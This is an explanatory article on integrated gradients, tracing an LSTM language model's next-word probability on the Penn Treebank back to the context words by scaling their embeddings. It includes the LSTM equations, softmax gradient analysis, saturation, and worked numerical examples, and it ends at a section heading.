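# Tracing a language model's next-word prediction to earlier words by scaling their embeddings

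## How a recurrent language model gets from earlier words to a next-word probability

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "all" is a likely next word after "so long and thanks for", and "wasn't" is an unlikely one. Input attribution traces such a probability back to the earlier words by giving each one a number, called its attribution, that measures its share in the model's output.

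In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Google researchers Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) proposed a way to compute these numbers. A neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. The researchers multiplied the embeddings of all the context words by a common factor between 0 and 1, tracked the predicted word's probability as the factor grew, and divided the rise among the context words. They called the resulting attributions integrated gradients. They developed the method mainly on an image-recognition network, then tried it on a drug-screening network and a model of newspaper text.

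### The newspaper text

The newspaper text is the Penn Treebank, a standard collection for testing language models. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, contains about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* in 1989. The usual split is 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for validation (choosing settings such as model size) and 82,000 for the final test.

Most researchers use a version of the text that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues prepared. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) reports that Mikolov's group put everything in lower case, replaced numbers with the letter N, turned line breaks into an end-of-sentence marker and removed the other punctuation. The dollar sign remained. Because of these changes, one sentence that Sundararajan and colleagues analyse contains the phrase "N minutes after the ual trading halt", where "ual" is the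 airline company UAL.

The last step was to keep only the 10,000 most frequent words and replace every other word with a single symbol, the out-of-vocabulary token. Merity and colleagues report that this token makes up 4.8% of the text. It causes a problem for the scaling method when it is the word to predict, because the model can give it a noticeable probability even when all the context embeddings are zero. Merity and colleagues also object that such a small vocabulary makes the corpus unrealistic, since much of the difficulty of real text comes from rare words and names.

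### From four words to one probability

One test sentence begins "the shareholders claimed more", and the next word is "than". Sundararajan and colleagues' model gives "than" a probability of 0.5307.

Their model follows a design from *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014), which describes a medium and a large version trained on the Penn Treebank. The model first looks up each word in a table with one row for each of the 10,000 words in its vocabulary. The row for "more" is the embedding of "more". In the medium version a row has 650 numbers, so the four-word context enters the network as 2,600 numbers. Training sets the values in the table, and afterwards "more" has the same embedding in every sentence. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on continuous quantities, so the network can process half the embedding of "more" just as it processes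 the whole, although no word in the table has that vector.

A recurrent network reads the embeddings one at a time, from left to right, and carries a summary of the text so far from each step to the next. In the simplest kind, the summary is one vector, the hidden state, which the network computes from the current embedding and the previous hidden state. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose information from distant words. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full." To predict "were", the network must still retain the plural "flights" after reading the singular "airline".

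The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, deals with this by adding a second vector, the cell state, which serves as a longer-lived memory. With $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, $h_t$ for the hidden state and $c_t$ for the cell state, the equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
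o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each of the first four lines multiplies the current input by a weight matrix $W$ and the previous hidden state by another matrix $U$, then adds the two products and a constant vector $b$, the bias. Training sets the matrices and biases, which then stay the same for every word. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The sign $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.

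The candidate $g_t$ is new content for the cell state, computed from the current word and the previous hidden state. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it is added. The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old cell state, so a gate entry near 1 keeps the stored number almost unchanged and an entry near 0 nearly erases it. The new cell state is the sum of the gated candidate and the gated old state. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state, which the rest of the network receives.

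For example, suppose one entry of the cell is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the candidate is −0.4 and the input gate is 0.5. The new cell value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. If the output gate is 0.7, the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.33.

Zaremba and colleagues stack two such layers. The first takes the embeddings as its inputs $x_t$, and the second takes the first layer's hidden states. Both layers start from zeros at the beginning of the text. After the fourth word, "more", the model predicts the next word using only the second layer's hidden state $h$.

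A final matrix turns $h$ into 10,000 raw scores, one for each word on the list. These are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the logit of word $w$, then

$$
p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}},
$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiation makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only differences between logits matter, because adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability as it was. The probability of a word can also fall while its own logit stays put, if a competitor's logit goes up.

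A probability of 0.5307 is high for these models. An even spread over the word list would give each word 0.0001. The large model of Zaremba and colleagues reached a perplexity of 78.4 on the test text, which is equivalent on average to choosing among about 78 equally likely words. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct words was therefore about 0.013.

### Recurrent models then, transformers now

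This was an ordinary choice of model in 2016. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) described the Penn Treebank result of Zaremba and colleagues as a benchmark that had stood for two years, and *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) called LSTMs a popular tool among language researchers. The design could still be improved. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) reported that, among models without certain add-ons that adapt to the test text, LSTMs with well-chosen settings beat the earlier published results on WikiText-2, a corpus about twice the size of Penn Treebank.

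Transformers have since replaced recurrent language models and read different units, called tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin explain that tokens are used because no word list is ever complete. The number of distinct words in a text grows roughly with the square root of its length, or a little faster, so new words keep appearing. Pieces of words can be combined to spell words that were not in the training data, which removes most of the need for an out-of-vocabulary token.

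Like a recurrent model, a transformer starts by looking up an embedding for each token and ends with logits and a softmax, as described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). In between, attention layers let each position draw directly on all the earlier ones, so no single running summary has to carry the whole text. It is therefore still possible to scale the embeddings and observe how the output changes, but transformers also normalise their internal vectors, which alters the effect of the scaling.

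### Gradients

The gradient of a function of one number is its rate of change, which is the slope of its graph. If a small step of size $s$ in the input raises the output by about $3s$, the gradient there is 3. For a function of many numbers, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number.

Under the softmax, the slope of a word's probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. For "than" this is 0.5307 × 0.4693, or about 0.249, so adding 0.01 to the logit raises the probability by about 0.0025. If the probability were 0.99, the same step would add only about 0.0001. The importance of a small change can therefore look quite different depending on whether it is measured by the logit or the probability.

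Attribution uses the slopes with respect to the embeddings. The example has 2,600 of these slopes, which together form the gradient at the input. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes them all in one backward pass from the output to the embeddings. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that this takes much less computation than altering the inputs one by one, which requires at least one new run of the model for each input.

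A reader wants one number for "more" rather than 650 slopes. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to get it. The first takes the length of the vector of slopes, which measures how sensitive the score is to that word. This length is never negative, so it cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. The second multiplies each slope by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. The sum is the rate at which the score changes as the word's embedding grows longer without changing direction.

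In a linear model, the gradient is enough to work out what each input contributes to the score. If the score is 3a + 2b, the slopes are 3 and 2 for any a and b, and the inputs contribute 3a and 2b. Sundararajan and colleagues start from this case because people who work with linear models have long used the coefficients as a guide to which inputs matter. An LSTM is not linear, so its slopes change with the input values, and the gradient describes the model only near the values where it is measured.

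### The attribution question

The task is to find how much each earlier word contributed to the predicted word's score. In the example, the answer is four numbers, one each for "the", "shareholders", "claimed" and "more". These numbers describe this one prediction by a model whose weights no longer change.

Two related questions are easy to confuse with tracing a prediction to earlier words. The first is which training text was responsible, for instance from which *Wall Street Journal* sentences the model learned that "than" tends to follow "more". The most direct test is to remove a sentence from the training text, retrain the model and compare its predictions with the original's. The second is which internal part of the network was responsible, such as a particular unit in the second layer. Researchers can test that by altering the unit while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues argue that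 all three lines of research use much the same techniques, including gradients. But finding that "more" accounts for most of the score of "than" does not identify the sentences from which the model learned the pattern, or the units that carry it.

Nor can one simply read the answer off the LSTM equations, though at first sight it looks possible. Starting from an empty memory, the cell state of the first layer after four words is

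$$
c_4 = f_4 f_3 f_2\, i_1 g_1 + f_4 f_3\, i_2 g_2 + f_4\, i_3 g_3 + i_4 g_4,
$$

with all products taken entry by entry. There is one term for each word, which looks like a ready-made division of credit. But the gates and candidates at each step depend on the previous hidden state, and so on all the words before. The term for "shareholders" contains $f_3$ and $f_4$, whose values depend on "claimed" and "more", and the term for "more" contains $i_4$ and $g_4$, which depend on the three words before it. The second layer and the softmax then mix the terms further. Any division of the score among the four words has to include some rule for sharing out these joint effects.

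## Scaling the context and plotting the score of the predicted word

The LSTM equations don't provide an easy way to divide credit for a prediction among the earlier words, so Sundararajan and colleagues ran the whole network on contexts with scaled-down embeddings and recorded the score of the predicted word.

### The procedure

1. Fix the context and the target, which is the word whose score the curve will follow. In the running example the context is "the shareholders claimed more" and the target is "than".
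2. Choose a scaling factor α between 0 and 1.
3. Look up the embeddings of the context words and multiply every number in them by α.
4. Run the model on the scaled embeddings, leaving its weights as they are, and record the target's score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for closely spaced values of α from 0 to 1.
6. Plot the score against α. The result is the scaling curve.

If $x$ stands for all 2,600 numbers of the four-word context and $F$ for the function that turns them into the target's score, the curve is

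$$
S(\alpha) = F(\alpha x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .
$$

At α = 1 the input is the ordinary text, so the curve for "than" ends at 0.5307. At α = 0 every context word has the same all-zero vector, so "more" and "the" are indistinguishable in the input. The model still produces probabilities because the biases in its equations do not depend on the input. Between these two values, scaling changes each embedding's length but not its direction. Each point on the curve requires one run of the model.

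### Curves for text, images and molecules

For the text experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues picked 20 random sections of the Penn Treebank test data. They gave their LSTM the first 10 words of each and plotted the softmax probability of the next word. All but one of the curves start near zero, fluctuate in the middle and are flat around α = 1. The exception was for the out-of-vocabulary token, which already had a noticeable probability at α = 0.

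The predicted word's score can fall as well as rise as α increases, because another word's logit may grow faster over part of that range.

The flattening is called saturation, and in this range small changes to the input barely change the score. The evidence for saturation in text is limited, because the researchers judged the curves by eye, without a measure of flatness, and looked at 20 contexts of the same length in one model.

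The tests on images provided more evidence. They used Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts pictures into 1,000 kinds of object. Here α multiplies the brightness of the pixels, so the picture goes from black to normal as α rises from 0 to 1. The curves for all 30 randomly chosen images flattened, most of them by about α = 0.2, even where the final probability was well below 1.

The logit of the winning class flattened too, so softmax, which levels off as a probability approaches 1, cannot be the only cause. The activations inside the network also flattened. In the deepest layer examined, which had 50,176 units, the activations for any α above 0.6 pointed in almost the same direction as those for the full image (a cosine distance below 0.01, where 0 means the same direction). The drug-screening network's curves, by contrast, were flat only between about 0.9 and 1.

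*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured where the flat part begins in three image networks. On average, the logit had completed 90% of its rise by α = 0.28 in Inception-v3, 0.38 in ResNet-50 and 0.49 in VGG-19. Saturation therefore varies a good deal between networks, and we should not assume that the curves for text flatten as early as the image curves.

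### Why a flat end defeats the gradient

If the score levels off before the embeddings reach full scale, the gradient at the full-scale input can be close to zero even for a word that raised the score a lot at smaller scales.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input. Let

$$
f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).
$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. Suppose the actual input is $x = 2$. The whole rise from 0 to 1 is due to $x$, since it is the function's only input. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so measuring the input's contribution by the gradient gives zero.

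With many inputs, the chain rule connects the slope of the scaling curve to the gradient:

$$
\frac{dS}{d\alpha} = \sum_i x_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x).
$$

At α = 1, the right-hand side is the gradient multiplied by the embeddings, entry by entry, and summed over all the words. If the curve is flat there, this sum must be near zero, but the individual terms need not be, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Miglani and colleagues found that in an image network the gradient remained well above zero where the logit curve was flat.

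Such leftover gradients can highlight the wrong parts of an input. Inception labeled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of those regions, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network could identify the camera without them.

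The LSTM's gradients were tiny. When it predicted "than", the context words had signed gradient scores of 0.0007 for "the", −0.0021 for "shareholders", 0.0054 for "claimed" and −0.0009 for "more". The largest was about 1% of the probability the scores were supposed to explain, and "more", the word a reader would pick first, had a slightly negative score. In the other example, the LSTM predicted the second "ual" in "and N minutes after the ual trading halt came news that the ual group". "After" and "news" both had larger gradient scores than the earlier "ual", which is the obvious clue, and all the scores were below 0.0001.

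Training relies on gradients, and earlier research had found that saturation can stop a network from reaching a good solution. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that well-trained networks still saturate because the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only once the network has learned those features well. They did not test this by tracking a network through its training.

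### Inputs the model never saw in training

The model's training never included an embedding of "more" scaled by half, so its output for such an input could be arbitrary and unrelated to how it handles real text.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues answer this mainly with results. The pixels that mattered along the curve looked sensible to them, and blacking out those pixels lowered the score. They also think Inception would naturally handle changes in brightness, since its training set presumably contained some dark pictures.

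Scaling an image's pixels changes its brightness, but a molecule has no equivalent property. In the drug-screening network, an input is 1 if, for example, an atom is carbon and 0 if it is not, so 0.5 describes no possible atom. The researchers argue that the input is still valid because the network's operations all treat their inputs as continuous numbers. They also do not expect the scaled values to be spurious inputs for the network, since they stay between 0 and 1.

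They offer a deeper explanation, which they call speculation. The image and drug networks are built from units that output zero until their input passes a threshold (ReLUs). As α grows, more of these units switch on, so the scaling passes through the events that build up the prediction. They suggest a similar argument holds for other operations, such as softmax, where the change is gradual. They also speculate, based on how Inception's gradients change with α, that the network first makes a rough prediction from the most distinctive features and then adjusts it using weaker ones.

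Little of this applies directly to the LSTM. Its training text contained no equivalent of dark pictures, and its gates use sigmoid and tanh functions, which have no sharp threshold. The point about continuous arithmetic does apply, but it shows only that the network will produce an output for an embedding scaled by half, not that the output is informative.

The researchers warn that blacking out pixels may lower the score simply because the network has never seen such a picture. Scaling the context is open to the same objection.

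### What softmax does to the gradient

The 2016 experiments plotted the predicted word's probability. One could also plot the logarithm of that probability, the word's logit, or its logit minus that of a competing word. The softmax formula shows that this choice affects both the shape of the curve and the gradients along it.

Let $p_t$ be the target's probability and $z_t$ its logit. Differentiating $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$ with the quotient rule gives

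$$
\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t}
= \frac{e^{z_t}\sum_v e^{z_v} - e^{z_t} e^{z_t}}{\left(\sum_v e^{z_v}\right)^2}
= p_t - p_t^2 = p_t(1 - p_t).
$$

For any other word $v$, only the denominator depends on $z_v$, and the same rule gives $-p_t\, p_v$. Writing $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the chain rule then yields

$$
\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla z_t - p_t \sum_{v \neq t} p_v \nabla z_v
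= p_t\left(\nabla z_t - \bar g\right), \qquad \bar g = \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v .
$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the words' probabilities. The gradients of the four scores differ as follows.

| Score traced | Gradient | Effect of adding the same amount to every logit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability $p_t$ | $p_t(\nabla z_t - \bar g)$ | None |
| Log-probability $\log p_t$ | $\nabla z_t - \bar g$ | None |
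| Logit $z_t$ | $\nabla z_t$ | Changes the score, and can change the gradient |
| Logit difference $z_t - z_r$ | $\nabla z_t - \nabla z_r$ | None |

The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ peaks at 0.25 when the probability is one half and shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. It is near its maximum for "than". The LSTM gave the second "ual" a probability of only 0.0062, which makes the factor about 0.006, so softmax reduces the influence of that word's logit about 160-fold.

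This accounts for much of the difference between the two sets of gradient scores. Dividing the gradient of a probability by that probability gives the gradient of the log-probability. The largest score in the "than" sentence becomes 0.0054 / 0.5307, or about 0.010, and the largest positive score in the "ual" sentence becomes 0.0000678 / 0.0062, or about 0.011, so the two sentences look similar on this scale. The values are still small compared with the gain of about 4 in log-probability when a word's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.53. So softmax squashing does not seem to be the whole reason for the LSTM's flat ends either.

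Miglani and colleagues point out that softmax can either mute or amplify the gradients on the flat part of the curve, depending on where the curve ends. If the probability ends near 1, softmax multiplies the gradients on the flat part by a factor close to zero. If it ends near 0.5, this factor is largest on the flat part and much smaller at the start, where the probability is near zero, so the flat part counts for more relative to the rest.

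The gradient of the log-probability lacks the leading factor $p_t$, so it doesn't vanish when the target word is unlikely. It still shrinks towards zero as $p_t$ approaches 1, because $\bar g$ then approaches $\nabla z_t$. On a log scale, a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks as large as one from 0.01 to 1, so a curve can climb steeply while the word remains improbable. Lerma and Lucas (2023) note in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that training minimises the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so this score is directly linked to what the model learned. In their preliminary tests on images, however, it mostly produced the same heat maps as the plain probability.

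**Logit.** The logit avoids the squashing, but its value is partly arbitrary because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input and so changes the logits' gradients. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. After a small modification that left the network's outputs the same, heat maps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture for every class, while maps based on probabilities did not change.

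That modification was deliberate. Lerma and Lucas argue that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with equal probabilities and very different logit gradients, but they show only that this is possible. In practice, a single logit often behaves much like the log-probability, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities with methods that add up gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, because these methods do not depend on the gradient at the saturated end. They think logits may work better for methods that do.

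### Comparing the target with a rival

The logit difference has neither the squashing nor the arbitrary shift. Softmax divides both words' exponentials by the same sum, so

$$
z_t - z_r = \log \frac{p_t}{p_r}.
$$

If "than" has a probability of 0.5307 and some rival has 0.05, the difference is log(10.6), or about 2.4. Using this score narrows the question to why the model ranked "than" above that rival.

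Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that it is often better to ask why a language model predicted one word rather than another than to ask only why it predicted that word. A next word has to fit in grammar, number, tense and meaning, and a single attribution mixes the evidence for all of these. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give most of the credit to the last word, "from", which explains why an "-ing" form follows. "Dog" stood out when they asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" stood out when the alternative was "walking".

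The researchers tested the idea on 12 sets of sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection in which each pair differs in one grammatical point. One pair contrasts "Many teenagers were helping themselves" with the same sentence ending in "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which ending is correct, so a good attribution should rank it highly. The researchers marked such words by rule and scored each method by the average of 1/rank, so a perfect score is 1 and always ranking the word second gives 0.5.

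For the gradient multiplied by the embedding, using a rival raised the score from 0.58 to 0.64 on GPT-2 and from 0.57 to 0.59 on a similar model, GPT-Neo. Random attributions scored 0.58 on GPT-2 and 0.59 on GPT-Neo, so the gradient method did no better than chance on GPT-Neo even with a rival. For erasure, which blanks one word at a time and measures the change, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.65 on GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 on GPT-Neo. The improvement is consistent but small. On GPT-2, the rival clearly helped only when the model had preferred the correct sentence.

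In a second test, ten graduate students in machine learning gave 4,000 answers guessing which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Without any attribution, they were right 61.4% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 64.0% with the gradient method, or 65.6% when it included a rival, and to 63.1% with erasure, or 64.6% when it included a rival. The students also found erasure useful 65% of the time when it included a rival, compared with 47% when it did not.

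Any of these scores can serve as $F$ in a scaling curve, though Yin and Neubig did not scale embeddings. *GrAInS* (2025) combines the two ideas by applying integrated gradients to the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a dispreferred one, both in language models and in models that also take images. It avoids plain gradients, again because of saturation. When a model is confident, the gradient can be small even for an essential token.

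The choice of score can change which words appear to matter, as experiments with activation patching show. This technique copies internal activations from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports such an experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out much more when the score was probability than when it was the logit difference. The ratio expressing the token's relative effect was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference when the prompt was corrupted by replacing tokens, and 1.74 and 0.77 when it was corrupted by adding noise. The paper also warns that probability can hide components that count against the answer. The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ may explain this, since lowering the logit further hardly changes the probability when it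 is already near zero.

A suitable rival token for a logit difference can be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used logit differences to study mistakes that small language models made on four standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to be at least 1 higher than the alternative's, which makes the wrong token at least about 2.7 times as probable. They found such a pair for 17% of failures on the agent benchmark GAIA2, and for about 20% in coding, 21% in instruction following and 41% in mathematics.

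Where a pair existed, attribution to the input was often informative. In one case, a user had forbidden commas, but a model with 0.6 billion parameters still preferred a comma to "and". The word "commas" in the instruction had almost no effect against the comma in this model, but a clear effect in a model with 4 billion parameters. Many of the mathematical mistakes remained unexplained, however, even after Tan and colleagues also traced the score through the model's layers.

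### Targets made of several tokens

The next word may consist of several tokens, which a transformer predicts one after another. The word's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For example, if "shareholders" splits into "share", with probability 0.2, and "holders", with probability 0.9 after "share", the word's probability is 0.18. Its log-probability is log 0.2 + log 0.9, or about −1.71.

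*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) traced only the first token of the next word, using its logit for the gradient-based methods and its probability for erasure. Tracing only the first token is simple, but it leaves out whatever the context contributes to the rest of the word, and other words may begin with the same token.

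*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) scores a word by the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which is about 0.86 in the example. Averaging keeps long words from getting larger scores just because they have more tokens. This score is a loss, so it falls as the prediction improves, and a helpful context makes the scaling curve go down.

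*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities instead, which works equally well for a whole answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a chosen part of a model's response or for the whole response, including the reasoning before the answer.

When the target has several tokens, one must also choose whether to scale the embeddings of the earlier target tokens along with the context. For example, "share" is already an input when the model predicts "holders". Liang and colleagues face a similar choice, although they replace context tokens with an end-of-sequence token rather than scaling them. They keep the response tokens fixed so that any change in the score comes from the context.

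### One curve for all the words

The curve has one value for each α, whichever score is plotted, because α scales the embeddings of all the context words together. It can show how much the context as a whole raised the score, and over which range of α, but not which word raised it.

The curve alone does not show how much each word contributes to the score. Suppose one linear model computes the score 3a + 2b, another computes 2a + 3b, and both inputs are 1. Scaling the inputs by α gives 5α in both models, so their curves are identical, even though most of the score comes from a in the first model and from b in the second. The models differ in their slopes with respect to each input. Separating the contributions of "the", "shareholders", "claimed" and "more" therefore requires the slopes with respect to each word's embedding along the curve.

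## Dividing the rise of the curve among the words

By the chain rule, the slope of the scaling curve is a sum over all 2,600 numbers of the context. Grouping these by word, with 650 for each, turns it into a sum with one term per word:

$$
\frac{dS}{d\alpha} = \sum_{w} e_w \cdot \nabla_w F(\alpha x).
$$

Here $e_w$ is the full-strength embedding of word $w$, and $\nabla_w F$ is the list of 650 slopes of the score, one for each number in that word's embedding. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The term for "more" is the rate at which the score would rise if only the embedding of "more" kept growing while the other three words stayed at their current scale.

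Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradients along the curve interior gradients, because most of them come from inputs between zero and full strength. For the photograph of the reflex camera, these gradients were largest at small α, where the pixels on the camera itself mattered most. The region above the camera gained importance only at larger α, where the gradients were close to zero and the score was hardly rising.

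A word's share of the whole rise is its term added up along the curve:

$$
A_w = \int_0^1 e_w \cdot \nabla_w F(\alpha x)\, d\alpha
= e_w \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_w F(\alpha x)\, d\alpha .
$$

These shares are the integrated gradients. The embedding is the same for every α, so it can move outside the integral, which leaves the word's gradient averaged over all scales. The only difference from multiplying the embedding by the gradient at the input is that this average replaces the gradient at full scale. If the baseline is not all zeros, the path runs from the baseline to the input, and the difference between the two replaces $e_w$.

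The formula produces one number, positive or negative, for each embedding entry, and a word's share is the sum of its 650 numbers. For images, the researchers instead added up the absolute values for red, green and blue, which makes a heat map easy to draw but no longer shows which pixels lowered the score.

### Completeness

The shares add up to the rise of the curve, a property called completeness. The proof takes one line, because the sum of the terms is the slope of the curve and the integral of a slope is the total change:

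$$
\sum_w A_w = \int_0^1 \frac{dS}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = S(1) - S(0) = F(x) - F(0).
$$

If the score at zero is negligible, the shares add up to nearly all of the predicted word's probability. Otherwise, as with the out-of-vocabulary token, they cover only the part that the context added.

Sundararajan and colleagues stated this result for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, but that condition is slightly too weak. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point. Adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. The path can also cause the result to fail. The function max(a, b) has a kink wherever a equals b, so if both inputs are 1, the straight path from zero runs along the kink and the function has no gradient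 anywhere on it. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, provided that the function has a gradient at almost every point of the path. These stricter conditions are needed for networks with ReLUs. The LSTM's sigmoid, tanh and softmax functions are smooth, so the fundamental theorem of calculus is enough for it.

Because of completeness, the shares are measured in units of probability. A share of 0.2 means that the word added 0.2 to the score as the embeddings were scaled up, and a negative share means that the word lowered it. The gradient at the input is not tied to the size of the score in this way. In an example from Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a blog post by the method's inventors, Inception recognised a fireboat with a probability of 0.999961, but the gradient multiplied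 by the image added up to only 0.000046.

Completeness says little about whether the division is right, however. Giving each of four words a quarter of the rise would also satisfy it.

### A two-word example

Suppose a model reads two words whose embeddings are single numbers, a and b, both equal to 1. It computes the logit 6a + 2b − 4 and turns it into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is softmax for a choice between two outcomes. Scaling both embeddings by α gives the logit 8α − 4, so the probability rises from σ(−4) = 0.018 to σ(4) = 0.982 as α goes from 0 to 1.

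The slope with respect to a is 6p(1 − p), and the slope with respect to b is 2p(1 − p). Along the curve they take these values:

| α | Logit | Probability | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.630 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.630 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.106 | 0.035 |

The gradient at the input is computed from the last row alone. Multiplying this gradient by the embeddings, which are 1, gives 0.106 for the first word and 0.035 for the second. These add up to 0.141, about 15% of the rise of 0.964.

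Integrated gradients use the whole table. Since the slope for a is always six eighths of the slope of the curve,

$$
A_a = \int_0^1 6\,\sigma'(8\alpha - 4)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{6}{8}\,\bigl[\sigma(4) - \sigma(-4)\bigr] = 0.723,
$$

and in the same way $A_b = \tfrac{2}{8} \times 0.964 = 0.241$. The two shares add up to 0.964.

Swapping the weights gives the logit 2a + 6b − 4. The scaled logit is still 8α − 4, so the curve does not change, but the shares swap to 0.241 for the first word and 0.723 for the second. The curve therefore determines the total of the shares, but dividing that total between the words requires the interior gradients.

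In this example, the plain gradient gets the ratio of 3 to 1 right and only the size wrong. With a different function, it can get the ranking wrong too. Let the score be 1.8 × min(a, 0.5) + 0.1b, again with both inputs at 1. Raising a above 0.5 doesn't change the score, so the first word's gradient at the input is zero, while the second word's is 0.1. Integrated gradients give the first word 0.9, which is what it contributed to the total score of 1.

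### Computing the shares

A real network has no neat formula for the integral, so one evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced scales and takes the average:

$$
A_w \approx e_w \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_w F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\, x\right).
$$

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a computer can process many steps at once as a batch. The code in the blog post is a few lines long and uses 50 steps by default.

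For the two-word example, different numbers of steps give these results:

| Steps | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.803 | 0.268 | 1.071 |
| 4 | 0.716 | 0.239 | 0.955 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.241 | 0.962 |
| Exact integral | 0.723 | 0.241 | 0.964 |

With two steps, one of the two gradients comes from the steepest point of the curve and counts for half the path, so the total overshoots and even exceeds 1, the largest possible rise in probability. Four steps are enough here because the curve has one smooth rise. Curves that fluctuate in the middle, as the LSTM's did, need more steps.

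Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for an LSTM translation system, which they describe as highly nonlinear. The method traced each piece of a German output sentence to the English input, linking "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning".

They also advise comparing the sum of the shares with the difference between the model's scores on the input and the baseline. This takes little computation, since the model runs only once on each. If the two totals disagree, they advise increasing the number of steps. A mismatch proves that the approximation is too coarse, but a match is weaker evidence that the shares are accurate, since an error in one word's share can offset an error in another's.

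### "Than" after "more"

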